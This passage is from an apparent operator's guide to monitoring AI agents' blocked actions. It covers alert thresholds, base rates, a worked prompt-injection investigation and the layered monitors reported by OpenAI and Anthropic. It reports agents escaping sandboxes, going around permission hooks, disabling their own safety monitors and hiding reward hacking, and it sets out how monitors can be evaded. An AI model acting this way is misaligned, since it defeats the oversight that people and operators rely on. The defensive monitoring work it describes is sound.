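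Google's multipliers don't suit blocked actions. Its one-hour rule fires at 14.4 times the permitted error rate, which for the fleet would mean 252 blocks in an hour. That limit suits an outage, where every request can fail at once, but it would miss nearly everything a security team cares about. A limit of three standard deviations is too low for hourly counts. Given how the fleet's blocks cluster, it would be 48 blocks, which two looping sessions in the same hour would usually exceed. That would happen about every other day. A limit of 80 would give a false alarm about once a year.

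Long windows also keep the alert on long after the problem has stopped. To prevent this, Google requires a second window, one-twelfth as long, to be above its limit too, so the alert ends soon after the errors do. For blocked actions, someone should read the sessions that triggered the alert even after it ends, in case an agent has found a way around the block.

Google advises against alerting only when a rise lasts for some minimum time. In its example, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never triggers a rule that requires ten minutes of failure. Such a rule could also miss an agent that retries in bursts.

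### Lowering thresholds after an incident

A team has good reason to lower its thresholds after an incident, because a real problem is more likely than usual and a delay could be harmful. But lowering the threshold on all 50 counters from six events a day to four would raise false alarms from about one a month to 28, and reviewers would need about 21 hours a month to check them. Lowering it to three would take 90 hours a month, more than half of one person's working time.

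Lowering the threshold only for counters related to the incident causes fewer false alarms than lowering it for all of them. If the team lowers the threshold to four events a day on five related counters and leaves it at six on the other 45, it should expect between three and four false alarms a month. Lowering the CUSUM limit from 7 to 4 on the same five counters would add less than one more a month.

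For a route that the repair should have closed, the threshold should be a single attempt. Suppose a team had expected one refused attempt in a hundred days through OpenAI's rebuilt package service. If the three refusals on 6 July had been independent, the chance of all three occurring in one day would have been about 1 in 6 million. But OpenAI lists them under the same minute, so they probably had a single cause, and the chance of one such event on a given day is about 1 in 100. That is much weaker evidence of a real rise, but it still justifies opening a session and reading it.

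A team can also set a lower threshold for taking a closer look than for waking someone up. A guide from the Chinese University of Hong Kong suggests three CUSUM limits, which give false alarms on average once in 20, 50 and 100 observations. Crossing the first calls for extra attention, the second for an investigation and the third for an immediate response. With daily observations, these limits would work for a handful of counters. With 50 counters, even the highest limit would call for an immediate response to a false alarm every other day on average.

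The team should write down when the thresholds it chooses will return to normal, and avoid changing them in response to alerts. If people raise a threshold after every alert, it will eventually stop triggering.

### What tests on agents have found

No published study appears to have tested these rules on daily counts of blocked actions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for this kind of monitoring and warns that interactions with a deployed model aren't independent, but offers no test. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies existing anomaly detectors by whether they assess a whole run or part of one, and neither kind targets a rise across a fleet over several days.

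The closest test is in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), which used a CUSUM to detect failures within single runs. Dubey set the alarm limit from one model's healthy runs, then applied it to another model on matched tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the second model's healthy runs and did no better than chance at telling healthy runs from failures. It worked fairly well after recalibration on the second model's own runs. An operator that changes its model should therefore expect to recalibrate its limits as well as its baseline.

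Dubey also compared a version of the monitor with simple fixed checks, such as recalculating a total from the figures the tools had returned. The monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, while the fixed checks caught 60% of failures and flagged no healthy runs. Dubey wrote those checks after looking at failures in the same data, which gave them an advantage, but on 120 new runs they still caught 54% with no false alarms. When a team can state exactly what an agent must never do, a rule that detects that action is likely to work better than a statistical limit.

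A CUSUM also transferred poorly between models in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which developed its rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. The CUSUM detected 6 of the 18 conversations in which behaviour drifted on the first of these two models, and 1 of 18 on the second. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

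*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) comes closest to monitoring a whole fleet, but its fleet was small and simulated. Helm and colleagues applied limits of two and three standard deviations to a measure of how the agents' answers changed over time. Their results support the concerns about frozen and rolling baselines. Limits set from a fixed period flagged ordinary learning as a fault, while limits set from a moving window missed an agent that slowly turned hostile. They suspect that no monitor can avoid both problems.

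Because the evidence is limited, an operator should test its rules on its own records before relying on them. It can run each rule over the clean period and count the false alarms. It can then add artificial attempts to the same data, such as two extra a day on one counter, and measure how long the rule takes to raise an alarm. A rule that raises ten false alarms in a clean month will probably raise at least as many in the month after an incident.

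## How do you tell an attack from a misbehaving agent or a harmless spike?

A count that passes its limit is probably not due to chance, but the cause may still be harmless. The table lists eight possible causes of a change in blocked actions and the pattern each tends to leave.

| Cause | Typical pattern | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy change** | Blocks under one rule jump when it takes effect, across many users and tasks | A policy replay predicts about the same number of blocks |
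| **Software or tool change** | Blocks on one tool start with a new release | The blocks stop when engineers restore the old version |
| **Retry loop** | One session repeats the same call, often within seconds | The share of blocked sessions hardly moves |
| **Scheduled security test** | Blocks appear under many rules at once, from a few known accounts | The testers' plan lists those accounts and times |
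| **New users or tasks** | First uses rise, but each familiar kind of task keeps its usual block rate | The refused calls fit what the users asked for |
| **Prompt injection** | Agents working for different users make the same odd call after reading the same material | The calls stop when someone removes the planted text |
| **Agent pressing on past a restriction** | Different calls aim at one goal after a block or an error | The agent does it again with no planted text in its input |
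| **Faulty control** | Blocks jump to nearly every call or fall to zero | A test action gets the wrong decision or leaves no record |

These patterns come mostly from reasoning, because operators rarely publish their blocked actions sorted by cause. One exception shows how much authorised testing can add to a set of alerts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biological misuse. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

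They also read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. This was sensible because Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. An operator should also read a few of the blocked actions that seem to come from a scheduled test.

Two causes can also combine. Anthropic caught rare cases of its Mythos 5.1 model working around broken permission hooks, software that checks a call before it runs. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. The hook failed first, but repairing it wouldn't have changed the model's willingness to go around it.

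The table leaves out malicious users because the blocks they trigger can resemble several of these patterns. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* separates agent overreach, where an agent goes beyond a legitimate goal, from misuse that a user directs. An agent investigating an outage might try to break into another system on its own or because its user told it to. The blocked call could be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to read the user's request. A careful attacker may also split the job into requests that look harmless separately, in which case the reviewer has to read the account's sessions together. Snowflake is a data company promoting its own detector, but the distinction doesn't depend on the product.

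### Start with the change log

A team should make the quick checks first:

1. Compare the start of the spike with the change log.
2. See whether the blocks concentrate in one session, user, rule or source of content.
3. Read what the agents did after the block.
4. Check whether they reached the same goal another way.
5. Repeat the input in isolation.
6. Search for the same pattern in allowed actions.

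All six can take a day or more, so a team that suspects serious harm should pause the affected agents without waiting for a verdict.

Suppose the invented fleet has 675 blocks in 485 sessions on a Tuesday, when the expected daily level is now 420 blocks in about 315 sessions. The change log lists a new rule that took effect at midnight and stops agents from submitting data to outside websites that aren't on an approved list. All 255 extra blocks came from this rule.

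When the team replayed calls from its clean period, the new rule produced only 30 refusals a day, or about 45 with retries. The rule change therefore explains the timing of the spike but only 45 of the 255 extra blocks, which leaves 210 unexplained.

This check works only if the operator can see its own changes and its agents' blocked actions on one timeline. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes comparing policy decisions, retries and overrides with software releases, rollbacks and security events. That timeline still leaves out changes the operator didn't make, such as an edit to a website its agents read.

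### See where the blocks concentrate

The 210 unexplained blocks occurred in 140 sessions, an average of 1.5 per session, so a single looping agent can't be responsible. Sixty people in several departments started those sessions, which makes it unlikely that one malicious user caused the blocks.

In all 140 sessions, the agent had read the same page on a supplier's website. Agents read that page in 200 of Tuesday's 2,000 sessions, and the new rule blocked something in 70% of those. It blocked something in 30 of the other 1,800 sessions, or 1.7%. The comparison is necessary because if agents had read the page in 1,900 sessions, finding it in all 140 would have been unremarkable.

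A cluster of blocked actions under one user can be misleading when agents share an account or pass work to one another. The account in the log may belong to an agent that was only following another agent's instructions. SC Media recommends tracing each handover back to the person who first authorised the work, because a team that skips this can end up restricting the wrong account. It suggests testing in advance whether the operator's systems can produce the full chain of handovers within two minutes.

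### Read what the agents did next

Someone on the team reads ten of the 140 sessions. In each, the agent tried to submit the user's account number to an outside form to "confirm" an order. No user had asked for this. After the refusal, seven agents went back to their original task, two repeated the call, and one emailed the account number to an address on the supplier's page.

These actions should count for more than the agents' reasons for them. When Anthropic tested new monitors on three of its models' break-ins, the monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the one by Mythos 5. That reasoning had led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm could follow.

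Anthropic avoids this problem in Claude Code by hiding the agent's prose from the classifier that judges its calls. The classifier also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which protects it from instructions planted in them. However, this means its denials can't show whether a planted instruction caused the call, so whoever investigates the spike needs the full record of the session, including what the agent read.

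The fourth check is whether any agent reached the same goal by another route. The team searches the 140 sessions for account numbers leaving the company through any tool, and finds six in which the agent sent one by email, which the policy allowed. Assaraf's standard for testing a block requires that the forbidden action have no effect outside the system and that the block leave a complete record. The new rule blocked every call it was written to block, but it failed this standard in those six sessions.

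On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to its evaluation but let the evaluation continue. The equivalent mistake here would be to identify the supplier's page and stop there. The page could still be legitimate, because a supplier might have a good reason to ask customers to confirm their orders.

### Repeat the input, then search the allowed actions

The team saves a copy of the page and gives it to fresh agents in an environment with no network connection and only invented account numbers. With the page unchanged, 14 of 20 agents try to submit a number. When the team deletes one paragraph about confirming orders, none of 20 do, so the paragraph caused the calls. If the agents had kept trying without it, the team would have suspected the model or the task instead.

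A single rerun wouldn't have been enough, because agents don't always behave the same way. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. The model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts to find out why each model acted as it did. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic strengthened the evidence that its environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An operator can use the same method to find out whether an agent has misunderstood its permissions or would go ahead without them.

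The isolated test shows what caused the calls but not whether anyone meant harm, so the team phones the supplier. The supplier didn't write the paragraph and doesn't own the form, so the paragraph is a prompt injection.

Last, the team searches earlier sessions for similar actions that no control blocked. It finds 260 sessions on Sunday and Monday in which agents read the page and submitted an account number to the form. None appeared in the block count because the rule didn't exist yet. The attack was already two days old when the rule change made it visible as a spike.

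The increase came from both a prompt injection, which succeeded at least 266 times, and the new rule, which harmlessly added about 45 blocks a day. The baseline should go up by only those 45. A team that stopped investigating after reading the change log might have raised it by 255, which would have counted the attack as normal activity.

### Why most alerts are false

Few investigations find an attack, even when the detector is good. Suppose one of the fleet's 2,000 daily sessions is under attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would flag about 20 harmless sessions a day, and at most one flag would be for a real attack.

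| | One attacked session a day | Ten attacked sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked sessions flagged** | 0.9 | 9 |
| **Other sessions flagged** | 20 | 19.9 |
| **Share of flagged sessions that are attacks** | 4% | 31% |

The base rate is the proportion of all sessions that are under attack, and people who ignore it greatly overestimate how likely an alert is to indicate a real attack. Axelsson (1999) applied this well-known statistical error to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and argued that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how rarely it raises a false alarm.

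Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (a later journal version) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so only 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion record could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 of the others. If it caught 70% of the intrusion records with the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

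The same alert deserves more weight after an incident because the base rate is probably higher. The weakness may still be open, and outsiders may have learned of it. In odds, the calculation is:

odds after the alert = odds before × (chance of a flag if attacked / chance of a flag if not)

The last term is 90%/1%, or 90, both before and after the incident. The starting odds change from 1:1,999 to 10:1,990.

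Further evidence multiplies the odds of an attack in the same way. Suppose a reviewer finds that the refused call had nothing to do with the user's request, and that this is 20 times as common in attacked sessions as in wrongly flagged ones. With one attack a day, the chance that the session is under attack rises from 4% to 47%. With ten a day, it rises from 31% to 90%. The same evidence could therefore reasonably lead one team to keep reviewing and another to shut the agent down. Multiplying this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, so a second detector that looks for the same words as the first adds little evidence.

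However, the base rate rises most for sessions that resemble the incident, and it depends on the model as well as the task. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one of its break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An incident therefore doesn't make an agent that sorts expense claims on another model ten times as likely to be misbehaving.

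Broader rules can also cancel the benefit. If they raise the share of harmless sessions that get flagged from 1% to 5%, only 8% of flagged sessions are attacks, even with ten attacks a day.

No team knows its base rate of attacks exactly, and a random sample won't determine it. If someone reads 300 random sessions and finds no attack, the rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean 20 attacked sessions a day. Recording the verdict on every alert is more practical. If 2 of the last 50 alerts under a rule were real, the team can estimate that the next one has roughly a 4% chance of being real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing false alarms as closely as real ones. An operator could do this by recording the cause of each false alarm, so that someone can correct the rule.

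### What published error rates mean

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic monitors misuse by giving Claude a short hidden instruction to assess each conversation after it responds. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%, a figure that is easy to misread.

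A stronger classifier, also a language model, determined which conversations counted as harmful. The 78% and 94% therefore measure agreement between two automated assessments, and misuse that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. By the usual definition, the 1% is the share of conversations that self-assessment flagged among those the stronger classifier labelled harmless.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful conversations are, and it can be far below 99%. It would be about 4% if 1 conversation in 2,000 is harmful, and about 44% if 1 in 100 is. Flags with these odds are better suited to review than to blocking, and Business Today reports that Anthropic's self-assessment marks conversations for later investigation and doesn't block them.

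Better models catch more violations, but most of their flags can still be wrong when violations are rare. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) reports a comparison of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1 conversation in 2,000 is harmful, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 0.8% with the smallest model to only 4.6% with the largest. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 28%, even with detection at 78%, which supports Axelsson's point.

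Claude Code's automatic approval reduces false positives by judging doubtful calls twice. The first stage is a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the second stage:

| | Harmless calls wrongly flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
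| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 4 of the fleet's 40,000 daily calls are dangerous. The first stage alone would flag about 3,400 harmless calls, and roughly 1 flag in 900 would be correct. Both stages together would flag about 160 harmless calls, and 1 flag in 50 would be correct. The second stage lets more dangerous calls through, but without it there would be too many flags to review. After an incident, a team might also review calls that the second stage cleared, but only for the tools involved in the incident.

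These rates may not hold on other work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios that varied how much a request could affect and how risky the setting was. The classifier missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the rest. The scenarios were artificial, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

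The stress test also shows why the share of correct alerts can't measure a detector's quality. In the test, 56% of all 253 actions had gone too far, and so had 27 (55%) of the 49 that the classifier blocked. A block therefore didn't indicate whether an action was acceptable, even though the share of correct alerts was far higher than 1 in 50.

When serious incidents are very rare, even a narrow filter leaves far too much for people to read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four break-ins the company already knew about, which took place over seven runs, but no others as severe. That is one serious run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

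### Whether to alert someone about every block

The best argument for alerting someone about every block is that attackers and misbehaving agents often fail before they succeed. The three refusals by OpenAI's rebuilt package service came days before the theft from Hugging Face, and an alert rule that required a pattern of blocks might not have flagged them.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. In Anthropic's tests, blocking requests as soon as self-assessment flagged them reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers could see which request was blocked and reword it. An operator that reviews refusals once a week is at a serious disadvantage if attackers can learn from each one within seconds.

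Reviewing everything would take more time than most operators have, however. The fleet's normal 420 blocks a day fall in about 315 sessions. At 45 minutes each, reviewing those sessions would take 236 hours, or about 30 people working full time. Real rates can be similar in size. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. At that rate, the fleet would produce 200 alerts a day. Anthropic presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were right.

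Reviewers also stop believing alerts that are usually false, a problem called alert fatigue. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, factories and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. By that standard, a detector whose flags are correct 4% of the time shouldn't page anyone on its own.

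Attackers can exploit reviewers who are used to false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false ones. Similarly, an attacker could plant text that causes harmless blocks for a few weeks before attempting anything serious.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding. Anthropic does something similar with self-assessment. Each night, its system groups the day's flags by organisation, and reviewers receive the accounts with several high-priority flags.

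Grouping flags by account helps because one account rarely gets many false flags by chance. If an account has 100 harmless conversations a day and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, it will get five or more flags on only about one day in 290. If ten of the 100 conversations are harmful and self-assessment catches 78% of those, the account will get five or more flags on more than 99% of days. These figures assume that false flags are independent, which is wrong for a customer such as a security firm, whose ordinary work could trigger them every day.

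Businesses that run Claude can now get similar groupings of their own traffic. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that on 23 November Anthropic began a public trial of a service that looks for misuse across several requests. The service sends suspicious cases to the customer's security team, which reads the transcripts and reports back.

Nightly grouping would have been fast enough for OpenAI's three refusals, as long as the team treated that route as important, but too slow on 19 July, when agents read hundreds of stored secrets in an afternoon. A refused attempt to read credentials, or to use a route that a repair should have closed, therefore justifies an immediate alert, while a refused request to an unfamiliar website can usually wait until the evening.

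## What do counts of blocked actions miss?

A count of blocked actions can't show when an agent misuses credentials it has permission to read. Alerting someone to every refused attempt to read credentials doesn't catch this misuse either. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to better behaviour.

### When the count falls

Suppose the invented fleet's blocks drop from the expected 420 a day to 250 in the third week after the incident, although the traffic and the rules haven't changed. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation that put the upper limit at 571 puts the lower limit at about 269:

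420 − 3 × √(6 × 420) ≈ 269

Only the first explanation in the table is good news, so a team that sets only an upper limit for alerts could miss a problem. A team could easily leave out the lower limit if it assumes that a low count is always good.

| Why blocks fell | What the team might see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents stopped trying** | Agents ask users for help more often, or choose safer methods | Give agents fixed test tasks that used to provoke the attempt |
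| **Agents found a permitted route** | Allowed calls to another tool rise | Search the allowed calls for the same target |
| **Agents moved to an unmonitored tool** | The enforcement point checks fewer calls per session | Compare its log with network or operating-system records |
| **The log lost records** | Recorded calls fall, but agents finish as much work as before | Send a test action that the control must refuse |

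It makes sense to send the test action first, because it takes a minute and a permitted route takes longer to find. At the fleet's assumed retry rate of one in three, the missing 170 blocks represent about 113 separate attempts (170 × 2/3). An extra 113 allowed calls would be too few to notice in a daily total of 40,000, so the team has to search by target or destination.

Even a real improvement is hard to confirm. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which discusses models that secretly pursue their own aims, warns that when bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may only have learned to hide it better. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training run, so that the model gains nothing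 by hiding from the monitor.

Most operators don't train their own models, but they run a similar risk if they keep rewriting an agent's instructions until the blocks stop. The version that produces the fewest blocks may be the one that steers agents towards methods that no control checks.

Agents sometimes lower the count of blocked actions by interfering with the controls that block them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents found models that removed validation checks that blocked them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring and launched some software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Operators should keep monitoring settings where agents can't change them and set an alert for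 any change.

Blocking an action also hides what the agent would have done next, a limit OpenAI acknowledges. To find out, a team can resume a recorded session in isolation, with a second model simulating the tools' responses. OpenAI uses this method to compare how different models continue from the same point. However, a model may behave differently if it notices inconsistencies in the simulated responses. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An agent may therefore behave worse in an isolated run than it would in real use.

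### Attempts that no rule refuses

Counts of blocked actions can miss a violation that is spread over time, because each action stays under the limit. Suppose a rule blocks any export of more than 100 customer records. An agent that exports 90 records in each of 50 sessions takes 4,500 records without being blocked. A running total for each credential and destination, kept over several weeks, would reveal this. An agent that compiles monthly reports might reach the same total legitimately, so the team needs separate totals for different kinds of agent.

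Agents can also divide the work. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated and 700 took part in the attack. Many of their sessions were alarming on their own, but a more careful group might avoid that. If one agent finds a password, a second leaves it in a shared file and a third logs in with it, a reviewer of any one session sees only part of the theft. The team can look for a file, credential or outside address that links agents on unrelated tasks. Where agents routinely share files, it would help to check only the files that agents created and no person asked for.

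The use of a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose is the hardest violation to catch with rules that check each call separately. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a money transfer that is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, even though the transfer tool is working normally and the amount may be ordinary. They also cite STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that look harmless one at a time. Its creators report that more than 90% of the attacks succeed.

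### Monitors that judge the whole sequence

A trajectory monitor evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each action alone. It can learn what a normal sequence looks like or check the sequence against written rules.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It needs only the order of the tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a gateway can record, so it works without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It analyses past normal sessions to find which tools depend on others and which can run in any order. It then splits the sessions into short, stable sequences and summarises the conditions under which each makes sense.

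TraceAegis first checks the order of the calls in each new session. An agent that directs patients at a clinic normally looks up the symptoms before it chooses a department, so a session in which it chose the department first would fail this check. If the order is familiar, TraceAegis then checks whether the steps fit together. A session in which the agent sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check, even if every call was permitted and the order was normal.

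The researchers tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours for each. It scored 0.93 and 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct flags with the share of abnormal cases caught. It also detected attacks by a technology company's own security testers. These are good results, but the researchers built the test set themselves, and nearly a fifth of its cases were abnormal.

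Most flags would be false in real traffic, where abnormal sessions are rarer. If an F1 of 0.93 meant that 93% of flags were correct and that the system caught 93% of abnormal cases, the system would have wrongly flagged about 21 of the 1,300 normal cases, or 1.6%. At that rate, if one session in 2,000 were abnormal, only about 3% of flags would be correct.

A system that learns from history is also awkward to use after an incident. TraceAegis never removes a relationship it has learned. If it has learned misbehaviour as normal, later good behaviour won't correct that, so the team would have to rebuild the model from a period without misbehaviour. Agents that adapt to new restrictions will follow unfamiliar sequences of actions, so they may look abnormal for a while.

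### Rules about what must come first

Kekatos and colleagues took the second approach. They wrote five general rules in a formal logic that can refer to earlier events. Each rule requires an approval before a risky kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data outside or changing a device's settings. The first rule has this form:

at every moment, for every *a*: destructive(*a*) → approved(*a*) at some earlier moment

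They used recorded sessions rather than running any agents. They converted the recordings into lists of events and gave these to MonPoly, an existing program that checks such rules. One set of recordings came from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, and another from STAC.

| Recorded sessions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **STAC attacks** | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| **Successful AgentDojo attacks** | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
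| **Harmless AgentDojo sessions** | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The 29.3% figure comes from only 123 harmless sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22.0% to 37.8%. At 29.3%, the rules would flag about 586 of the fleet's 2,000 sessions every day. Kekatos and colleagues reasonably conclude that the rules are suited to choosing sessions for human review, not to blocking. Results also depended heavily on the type of work. In the banking tests, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless sessions, because a banking agent's normal work is moving money.

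Poor records explain much of this. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so every payment counted as unapproved, and the rules did no better than a list of risky kinds of action. A company that records who approved each call, and when, could expect fewer false flags. It could also use rules with time limits, such as requiring consent within the past 24 hours, which can't be applied to these recordings because they lack timestamps.

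An approval in the log can still be misleading. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool that confirms a deletion and then deleted the data. The rule raised no flag because a confirmation preceded the deletion. An operator should therefore accept only approvals from a person or a system the agent can't control.

Attackers can also exploit a rule's reliance on the record. The researchers tested a more specific rule about where details, such as those of a payee, came from. One line of planted text defeated a simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or adding false flags.

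The rules flagged 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks before the final harmful call and another 18% at that call. The early flags typically came only one call ahead. A person who reads flags the next morning could stop almost none of these attacks, but could still find out what the agents had done.

### OpenAI's layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of monitor. The system starts with checks that need little computing power and uses more on whatever looks suspicious. Its predecessor read a coding agent's session only after the session had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026), so it could not have stopped anything during the session.

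The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers used to detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity while it works. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. It also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Its most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex go straight to the second layer.

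There, a second model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. For Codex and the advanced training runs, the check happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A single turn can be long, and OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

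If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the agent's full history, look up what a test was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. One version looks for security problems that need someone to step in, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. This stage is the most likely to catch an agent that misreports its work, because network logs don't depend on what the agent wrote. Urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some also pause the work automatically.

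*AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run a probe that needs little compute before a model that needs more, though they use it to detect misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by agents. A company that rents a model over the internet generally can't see the model's internal activity, so it can't build the probe layer, but it can build the others. OpenAI's Codex monitoring already works without probes.

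OpenAI's staff may not be watching the agents that a company runs on OpenAI's models. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has adapted its monitoring system for some customers of its most capable models, but doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user why. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

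### How well the layers have worked

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop the agents.

The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and had used that knowledge to improve its monitors. It also ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. If the alert came close to 30 hours before the agents took data from Hugging Face, a simple check on outside connections could have raised one sooner, because agents had reached a public website about three days before the data was taken.

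The September case is better evidence because OpenAI didn't know it was coming. During a live training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

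This account also comes from OpenAI, and it describes one success. Calculating how often the monitors catch escapes would require knowing how many they missed.

Outside researchers may soon provide a better test. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have access to the monitoring systems and assess whether they would detect a model covertly working against OpenAI. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

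The second layer's greatest weakness is that it relies on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than earlier models, and The Stack reports that AISI's independent review confirmed this. In its own assessment, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. An operator that relies on a model to read its agents' reasoning should therefore retest that monitor whenever it changes the agents' model.

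### Estimating what every monitor missed

People sometimes notice problems that monitors miss. OpenAI has described using a model to read users' reactions for signs that something went wrong, even when the users hadn't realised it themselves. That could help with an agent that talks to customers, but an agent working overnight has nobody to react to it. Random review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first, so it can also be used to estimate how many violations remain undiscovered.

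Suppose the fleet's team takes all 20,000 sessions from ten days, chooses 1,000 at random and finds one violation. The best estimate is that about 20 of the 20,000 sessions contain one:

1/1,000 × 20,000 = 20

The 95% range around that estimate is roughly 0.5 to 111. At the upper end, 0.56% of sessions contain a violation, and a sample of 1,000 would include at most one of them only 2.5% of the time. At the lower end, violations are so rare that the sample would include at least one only 2.5% of the time. The true minimum is one, because the team has already found one.

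If the sample had contained no violations, the total could still be as high as about 74. Reviewing 5,000 sessions and finding five would again give an estimate of 20, with a narrower range of roughly 6 to 47.

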